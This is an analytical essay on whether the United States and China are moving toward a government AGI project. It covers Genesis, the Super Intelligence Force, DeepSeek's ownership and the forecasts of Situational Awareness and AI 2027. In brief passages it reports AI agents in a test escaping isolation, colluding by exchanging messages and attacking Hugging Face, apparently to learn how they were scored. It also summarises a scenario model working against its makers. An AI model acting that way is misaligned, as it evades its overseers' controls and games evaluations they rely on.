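The Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has many. The order asked for at least 20, the Energy Department published 26 in February 2026, and by July there were 33. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, speeding up the design of weapons parts, managing the power grid, searching decades of NASA's data for discoveries and tracing nuclear debris to its source. Among the 278 projects the department chose in July, the largest award was $60 million over three years for an effort led by Idaho National Laboratory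 to halve the time it takes to develop a reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

The Department of Energy's overall aim for Genesis is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Its launch announcement compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. This aim is harder to check than a Moon landing, because economists disagree about how to measure research productivity.

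Genesis's 33 goals are a good reason to object to the comparison, but a weaker reason to object to the programme. A tool that helps in many sciences should have many uses, and ARPA did well by funding many lines of work at once. The comparison fails for race scenarios mainly because none of the goals is to build a more general AI. Even if its only goal were a better reactor, Genesis would not be a national AGI project.

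### An alarm about American systems

Washington's next initiative followed a shock from an American company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. The report found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

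Sputnik and R1 had both raised the fear that a rival was ahead, while the attack on Hugging Face raised the fear that companies could not control what they had built. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by then several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, wanted more government oversight, and Trump was resisting them. Eisenhower's critics in 1957 had wanted him to spend more and move faster, but in 2026 much of the pressure was for restraint.

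On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but compliance is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord gives the government no role in the companies' research.

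Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (2026) in The White Rabbit Report, a commentator's newsletter. A federal body with "Super Intelligence" in its name therefore deals with AI in general, and not necessarily with superintelligence as researchers use the term.

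### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton, a lawyer, headed the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and had become director of national intelligence in August. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was once a managing partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

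Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Force can study, coordinate and recommend. It has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027, within days of a report that the Pentagon's new committee on advanced AI must submit to Congress. The charter, which Politico obtained, allows an extension. The members must also examine threats to banks, power, transport, farming and water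 supplies.

The charter's most consequential idea may be a legal duty for AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, though the Force will only examine the idea. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that members will consider how the government could respond better with its existing authority. The Force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The White House has published few details about the Force and no budget.

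Trump presented the Force as a sequel to the accord. In a post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, he wrote that it would ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". But according to Mint, he had promised an AI task force about a month earlier. That puts the promise in early September, before the accord and shortly after METR's report on Hugging Face. The charter's coverage of breaches and evaded safeguards also closely matches the summer's events.

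These dates make the attack on Hugging Face a likely cause of the Force's creation, though Trump did not name it and the companies' warnings may have mattered as much. Competition with China shaped what the Force was asked to weigh, including the cost of regulation. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*. Nothing in the public record suggests that a Chinese advance prompted the Force's creation, and R1 was already more than twenty months old.

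Democrats objected that the Force had too little power. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority. The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. That task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group and advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It prosecutes people who misuse or steal AI and has no role in building it.

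### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. That is stronger evidence of public concern than anything pollsters found in 1957, though voters who disliked a new data centre in their county may have had little interest in who leads the world in AI.

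The plans for the new Congress are mostly about rules. Trahan is rewriting a bill on advanced AI to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that would investigate AI malfunctions and inform Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

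Nvidia's dealings with China caused alarm again in November, after reports that a customer had allegedly helped Chinese buyers get restricted chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted the customer and narrowed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence act. As they had after R1, officials and members of Congress responded first with export controls.

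The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until the department had staff and safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to release advanced systems, and superintelligence would remain illegal. The pause would cover any system that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

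The new department would have more authority over the frontier labs than Genesis and the Force have together, but it would use it to restrict them. The bill would not make the state an owner or developer of AI. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in the Senate, and he plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill is still unlikely to pass. Trump has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The Democrats would need more than thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate, and not all Democrats support a ban.

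### Proposals for state ownership

On 5 June 2026, before the summer's incidents, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said it "would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund", under which OpenAI would have donated shares to the government. It adds that Sanders wanted to go further and Anthropic stayed out.

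A stake of this kind would fall short of a national AGI project, because a minority shareholder collects dividends and perhaps votes at meetings but does not decide what the company builds. It is more like the 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue that the administration asked for in 2025, since both would give the government income from a private business. That income could make the government less willing to restrain the companies. Neither the accord nor the Force's reported charter includes such stakes.

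Adam Thierer, who had told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek had stunned him, opposed any move in this direction. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage or own the new technology, always in the name of safety, jobs or security. The journalist Spencer Ackerman took the opposite view in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. His argument is based on the danger posed by the owners and does not require a Chinese lead. A national project could also begin for that reason, which is not how the race scenarios describe it.

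### Genesis and the Force under the four tests

Much of Genesis was under way before November 2025. The Energy Department already had the laboratories, the supercomputers and much of the data, and the Action Plan had called for investment in AI for science. The order added the plan to connect the laboratories, supercomputers and data. The Force is a new body of existing officials, and Clayton has taken over Sacks's informal role as AI "czar".

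Neither initiative has clearly brought new federal money, though that could change for Genesis as soon as Congress settles the fiscal 2027 budget. Neither has given the government new legal authority over AI companies, although the Force could recommend such authority in its report.

In Genesis, the state directs only its own laboratories and the scientists it pays. The frontier labs still make their own decisions. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical*. He was also asking for a legal speed limit, because no official had the power to set one. On the evidence up to early December 2026, neither Genesis nor the Force owns or directs the development of frontier AI.

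It is too early to say whether the two initiatives will last. Gil describes Genesis as a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its full scale unless Congress adopts it. Until then, Genesis, like the Force, depends on the president's support. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the day he took office, and the next president could end both just as quickly.

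## China's responses to AI shocks, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

Race scenarios often assume that Beijing can move faster than Washington because the Communist Party does not have to win votes in Congress or persuade company boards. China's leaders have faced several AI shocks since 2016, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and their responses can be used to test that assumption.

### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

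In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, which people in China have played for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

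In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, calls Ke Jie's defeat China's Sputnik moment and notes that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* applies the term to the 2016 match instead. According to CNAS (2017), two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the games had spurred politicians to invest.

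The choice of match matters because a government could hardly draft a plan with targets up to 2030 in 54 days. In 2015 the State Council had issued guidelines for "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread digital technology through the economy, and AI was one of the fields it covered. Ministries then wrote a three-year AI plan to carry out those guidelines, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. They published it in May 2016, ten weeks after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. The match may have hurried the ministries, but they were already under instructions to develop AI.

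Meanwhile the computer scientist Pan Yunhe was leading a study of Chinese AI strategy. An author's note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online credits him with a pivotal role in drafting the 2017 plan. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) had already made suggestions for China. His main subjects included big data, crowd intelligence, hybrid systems of people and machines, and autonomous systems. The 2017 plan's priorities for basic research are almost the same. Before Ke Jie's match, the government added AI to its large research projects for 2030 in February 2017, and the premier mentioned AI in his annual report to the legislature for the first time in March.

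Ke Jie's defeat explains none of the main ideas in China's 2017 AI plan and probably little about its date. Lee Sedol's defeat is more likely to have influenced the plan, since it came early enough to persuade politicians to take up what Pan and others were preparing, as Kingdon's model would predict. But officials had other reasons to act. A lecture to senior Chinese officials, in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, discusses the plan alongside the national AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany and other countries. The vice minister of science, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan as a step in China's existing "innovation-driven development strategy", according to China Daily's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

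The public side of the shock also differed from Sputnik's. American newspapers and senators amplified the alarm in 1957, whereas Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, as Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported. If AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment, it was one for officials and engineers rather than the general public.

### What the plan promised and who paid

Under the plan, China was to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The plan also set a target of more than 400 billion yuan (59 billion dollars) in annual AI industry output by 2025, according to Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). That figure is a target for sales, not government spending, for which the plan set no overall budget.

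Much of the money came from companies and local governments. China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Lee writes that Chinese venture capitalists supplied 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, and presents this as their response to the State Council's plan. But the plan was issued more than halfway through that year, so investors must have made some of those deals before then.

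Cities and provinces competed to show that they were following Beijing's lead. In 2018 Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, equal to a quarter of the output that the plan expected from the whole country's AI industry in 2025. The announced size of such a fund is what its organisers hope to raise from companies and banks over many years, so it is a poor guide to what the fund spent. Nobody has published a full account of the money by source, so any exact split between Beijing, the cities and the companies would be a guess.

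In November 2017 the science ministry set up a 27-person advisory committee headed by Pan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The ministry also chose Baidu to lead work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. The companies mostly received recognition for work they were already doing, and they kept their own staff, money and commercial plans.

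### The chip controls and ChatGPT

China faced two AI shocks in the autumn of 2022. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years. Its first national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, dates from 2014 and raised about 139 billion yuan. A second followed in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. The controls probably explain only part of the third fund's size, because the funds were already growing. The second was 47 percent larger than the first, and the same growth rate would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan, leaving about 44 billion to attribute to the controls. If the third fund had instead grown by the same number of yuan as the second, the controls would account for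 about 75 billion.

Two funds are weak evidence of a trend, and American pressure may have enlarged the second one too, because Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. The five-year interval between funds suggests that the third would have come in about 2024 anyway, but the controls probably made it bigger and its aims more urgent.

They also changed how the government thought about computing power. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that officials can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips, so they are trying to get more out of the chips China has. The plan would pool computing power in a national network, stop cities from building unneeded data centres, and move firms to large cloud providers. The rate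 of cloud use among Chinese organizations is about 28 percent, compared with 60 percent in the United States, which leaves scarce chips scattered among small installations.

China first responded to ChatGPT with regulation. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and a milder final version in July, which required companies to pass a security assessment before offering some chatbots to the public. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, calls the underlying approach permissive because the state lets companies go ahead and steps in when a concrete risk appears.

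That April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second meaning fits a model like ChatGPT well enough. Technology giants and start-ups built China's answers to ChatGPT, and the government did not start a national laboratory to match OpenAI. One of the start-ups was DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund.

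### How Beijing treated DeepSeek's success

R1 was also a shock in China, but a welcome one that led officials to judge their country's position more favourably, while Americans judged theirs less favourably. Meicen Sun, an information scientist quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

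Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on 20 January 2025 about the government's annual report. R1 came out that day, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek therefore had the leadership's attention, probably because of V3, before it alarmed investors. On 17 February Liang was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping, along with Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei. Xi used the meeting to reassure private companies after years of tighter regulation. Within weeks city governments, hospitals and state-owned companies were installing DeepSeek's models.

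China also set up new funds around the time of R1's release, though not clearly because of it. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, with about 60 billion yuan, was registered on 17 January 2025, three days before the release. On 6 March the head of the state planning commission announced a venture capital fund that aimed to draw about 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years, for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. Planning for a fund that large had probably begun before R1.

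China's treatment of AI researchers and executives changed more sharply. In March 2025 officials advised leading AI executives not to visit the United States for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and heads of state companies, but had rarely done so for people at private firms. In September 2026 the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

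These reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody knows how many people the limits cover. R1 is only one possible cause. Chinese officials also grew more worried when Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for 2 billion dollars. Beijing then ordered Meta to undo the deal. Still, the limits are the strongest new use of state power over China's frontier labs since R1, and they have no American counterpart. They let the government keep researchers in the country, but they don't let it decide what those researchers build.

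### Who owns and directs DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Its first round raised about 51 billion yuan, and its second, that autumn, raised about 105.5 billion. The table shows some of the main investors, with amounts in billions of yuan.

| Investor | First round | Second round | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported | Controls the company |
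| Tencent | 10 | 10 | No |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | 10 | No |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | About 1 | None reported | Yes |
| China Mobile, state-owned | None reported | About 8 | No |
| Citic Securities, state-backed | None reported | About 8 | No |

In DeepSeek's first funding round, private investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and keep their money there for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly, with voting rights and the freedom to sell, according to a report by The Information. *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, in The Standard, relays the report, which Reuters could not verify. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, from the newsletter CIW, describes the deal as a new template for Chinese AI, in which the state is the only outsider with a say. But the fund's 980 million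 yuan bought roughly 0.25 percent of the company at that round's valuation, and Liang controlled about 84 percent before the round, so the fund cannot outvote him.

State-backed companies were much more prominent in the second round. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the investors' shared platform owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, which gives China Mobile an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, on Hangzhou's city news site, that the investors again have no votes. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts the state-owned share of the funding at 27 percent, but it mixes up the two rounds. If that figure is right for the second round, state investors hold less than 5 percent of DeepSeek through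 that round. Citic Securities also has a commercial reason to take part, because it is preparing DeepSeek's planned stock market listing.

Shareholdings are a poor guide to state influence in China, where officials can also put pressure on a company through permits, travel approvals and access to chips. The best evidence that they tried to direct DeepSeek's work comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that it went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips.

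Liang chose DeepSeek's goal himself. Before its first funding round, he told investors that AGI research would come before short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that he stressed the point repeatedly. In 2026 the leading Chinese labs were competing for each other's staff, whereas some race scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, have Beijing merge them. CIW reports that DeepSeek researchers had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Liang sought a valuation so that he could offer the rest stock options with a clear price. Tencent was also one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors. As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, the state does not control DeepSeek and has not merged it with another company.

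### AI Plus and the five-year plan for 2026–30

China's main AI policy since R1 is the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued in August 2025 to promote the use of AI. CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), summarizes them as a push for faster adoption in virtually every industry and part of society. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the targets are more than 70 percent adoption of new AI applications, such as agents and smart devices, by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials could count adoption generously, for example by including phones with built-in assistants.

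The government first announced AI Plus in 2024, before R1's release, according to Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, so R1 did not inspire it. R1 may have influenced the policy's emphasis on open-source models, though, since DeepSeek had just shown how much attention they could win abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* reports that the guidelines stress the role of state capital but also encourage patient private investors.

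The legislature passed the five-year plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. In Euclera's translation, the government promises to "improve advanced process manufacturing capabilities" and to develop high-performance processors. Officials are also to build national computing clusters, buy computing services and gather training data, and the government pledges "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, finds much more emphasis on security than in the last plan, which predates the October 2022 controls. He also notes that the new plan includes a call to "explore" the development of AGI.

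### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This supports the view of the American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, which saw China as a rival in the same race. Xi Jinping's language supports it too. In a *People's Daily* article translated by the newsletter Sinocism, Zhang and Huo (2025), an academic and a state planning commission official, cite Xi's call to use "the advantages of the new type of whole-nation system" in AI. China used the older "whole-nation system" to pool people and money to build nuclear weapons and a satellite in the 1960s, so it is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The plan, Xi's language, the travel limits and the state fund's vote at DeepSeek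 together look like the beginnings of a national AGI project.

Xi then tells officials, in the same sentence, to "stress application orientation". Most specialists who have read the plan closely think this is the policy's main emphasis. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", though she finds it equally telling that there are any. She says American debate follows the labs' predictions of AGI, while Chinese officials steer companies towards improving existing industries and using scarce computing power efficiently.

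The plan's instructions to companies are also hard to reconcile with a directed project. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that it gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose their technical routes, partners and spending when they work on state-funded projects. A Chinese Manhattan Project would take away those choices. According to Murphy, the plan gives companies this autonomy because too many of China's discoveries stay in state universities and institutes, and planners want companies to turn more of them into products.

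Official documents cannot rule out a secret programme, and the Manhattan Project was secret. A Chinese programme also need not resemble OpenAI's. The government has supported a Beijing institute for general AI since 2020, and the five-year plan promises to "delve into physical AI", meaning models that control robots. Anyone who watches only chatbots could miss progress there. But a large secret effort would need chips and researchers from the same limited supply that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are competing for, and those companies would probably notice the loss.

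The way Beijing allocates computing power may therefore show its aims sooner than speeches do. A government that wanted AGI quickly and had too few chips would concentrate them in one laboratory. According to Triolo, the plan is meant to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized firms, which spreads the chips out. Under the plan, officials are also to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a national AGI project would need. If Beijing builds them and reserves them for one company or a merged team, there will be much stronger evidence of a state drive for AGI.

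## How race scenarios start a government AGI project, and what the cases say about them

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Beijing starts to concentrate its chips and researchers in this way in the middle of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known forecast of an American government project. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both used to work at OpenAI. Both texts give dates and causes that readers can check against the cases from 1957 onwards. A rival's public triumph does not start the American project in either text.

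### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He also argues that no other option is sane.

In his account, AI keeps improving until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is near. The first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" happen along the way, such as an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or breaks into critical systems on its own. He also thinks the exposure of Chinese spying inside American labs is fairly likely to help set off the final decision. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

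The labs then "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, and compares it with the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect the army to employ the researchers.

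He relies on two precedents. In early 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved Covid spending worth more than 10 percent of gross domestic product. The atomic bomb project took longer to start. Albert Einstein warned the president in 1939, but the committee set up in response took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi just 6,000 dollars. It then ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941, and the full effort began that December.

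These precedents are closer to his forecast than Sputnik is, but they are imperfect too. Covid was killing people, most of the money went to households and businesses as relief, and the government did not put any industry under a single command. The bomb project expanded in the month the United States entered the Second World War, so agreement among scientists was not the only change.

### The two paths in *AI 2027*

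In *AI 2027*, China is the first to start a government AGI project. Its leader distrusts software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race. The country has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain (both are fictional). He orders Chinese companies to share their research. Over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to one site at a nuclear power plant. The project is a response to a lag that officials have watched for some time, not to a single event.

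The American government moves in smaller steps, most of them in response to something OpenBrain has built or lost.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What Washington does |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human hackers | Decides against nationalization and adds security rules to a defence contract |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent |
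| August 2027 | AI systems are doing most AI research | Tightens chip controls and wiretaps staff, and plans for a takeover of rival companies' data centres |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against its makers | Sets up an Oversight Committee with the company |

In February the president listens to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By October government officials sit on the committee that decides whether OpenBrain may keep using its newest model. This comes close to a national AGI project, but company leaders also sit on the committee. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and OpenBrain remains a company.

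*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a similar reaction to theft. China steals a model, and the White House adds soldiers and intelligence officers to the companies' security teams but does not take over the research.

### Four kinds of trigger

R1 was a public success for a rival, but it did not lead to an American government AGI project. That is evidence against commentators who treated it as a second Sputnik, but little evidence against Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*, because neither expected such an event to prompt Washington to act. Aschenbrenner mentions a large Chinese effort only as something officials will probably know about by the time Washington acts.

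Both texts involve theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted, in a passage quoted in Axios' summary, that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard to check because a stolen idea can be passed on in conversation without anyone noticing. A stolen model is easier to detect. In *AI 2027*, the file is several terabytes, and a monitoring program catches the transfer. A theft of that kind could shock Washington, but by early December 2026 no exposed theft had led the government to take over a lab.

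The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real event to the other two triggers, dangerous capability and a leak. It resembles Aschenbrenner's example of autonomous hacking and happened about when he expected the mood in Washington to darken. The public learned of it when Hugging Face disclosed it. In *AI 2027* the government gains seats on the committee that oversees the model, whereas the White House accord left oversight to each company's own board.

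The test is incomplete, because the attack killed nobody and did not shut down a hospital or power grid. Aschenbrenner imagined something more frightening. Even so, the response in 2026 was much milder than the one either text describes.

The Chinese half of *AI 2027* has also not happened on schedule. Beijing had not merged China's leading labs by early December 2026, and the closest it has come is restricting researchers' travel.

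### What the forecasters have said since

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think its authors expected AGI in that year. In notes added to the scenario in late 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the first AI able to do all the programming work of a leading company's best engineer. In July 2025 the authors moved their median back by a year and a half.

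The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025 moved the milestones back by about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", and he wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group updates its forecasts every few months, so these figures give its view at the start of 2026.

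Moving the dates also changes which president has to respond. If everything in the American path happened three years later, Agent-2 would be stolen in early 2030, under a president who took office in January 2029. The advisers who talk the president out of nationalization in the scenario might have no influence on that person.

Forecasts have moved in different directions. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One on 19 November 2026, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Aschenbrenner's forecast window for a government project runs until the end of 2028. By September 2024 he was running an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), so he also has a financial stake in how AI develops.

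### From alarm to a directed project

For a shock to start a government AGI project, it has to cause alarm, the alarm has to lead to funding, and the funding has to pay for work that the state directs.

The first link is the strongest, since Sputnik, Gagarin's flight, Japan's computer plan and R1 all alarmed some people in Washington. Pollsters found the public calm in 1957, but that does not count against the scenarios, which depend mainly on alarm among officials. Sputnik, however, was visible to everyone, and critics could use it to press the president. In *AI 2027*, only OpenBrain's leadership and staff, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do, and the public learns the truth about its successors months later. A president may find it hard to get money from Congress to respond to a danger its members don't know about.

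The Manhattan Project avoided this problem by keeping its work secret from Congress. Aschenbrenner notes this and thinks the country should not do it again. It probably could not, because trillions of dollars of spending on chips and power stations would be impossible to hide, unlike a programme that peaked at 0.4 percent of the economy and was hidden in a wartime budget.

Alarm has not reliably brought money. Congress approved money for the Moon landing within months, gave DARPA's Strategic Computing programme about three-quarters of its planned funds, and added nothing for a state AGI effort after DeepSeek released R1. Kennedy could act within six weeks because NASA already had a costed plan. No comparable plan for AGI is public. Aschenbrenner leaves the details of his merger for "another day" and complains that almost no one has worked on how to organise it. The American commission that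 called for an AGI programme in 2024 did not supply a plan either, though the report that the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI must send to Congress could provide part of one.

*AI 2027* skips the second link. OpenBrain pays for its own data centres, and the government gains influence over it through a contract. The history of what governments have been able to make companies do is therefore a better guide to this scenario than the history of budgets.

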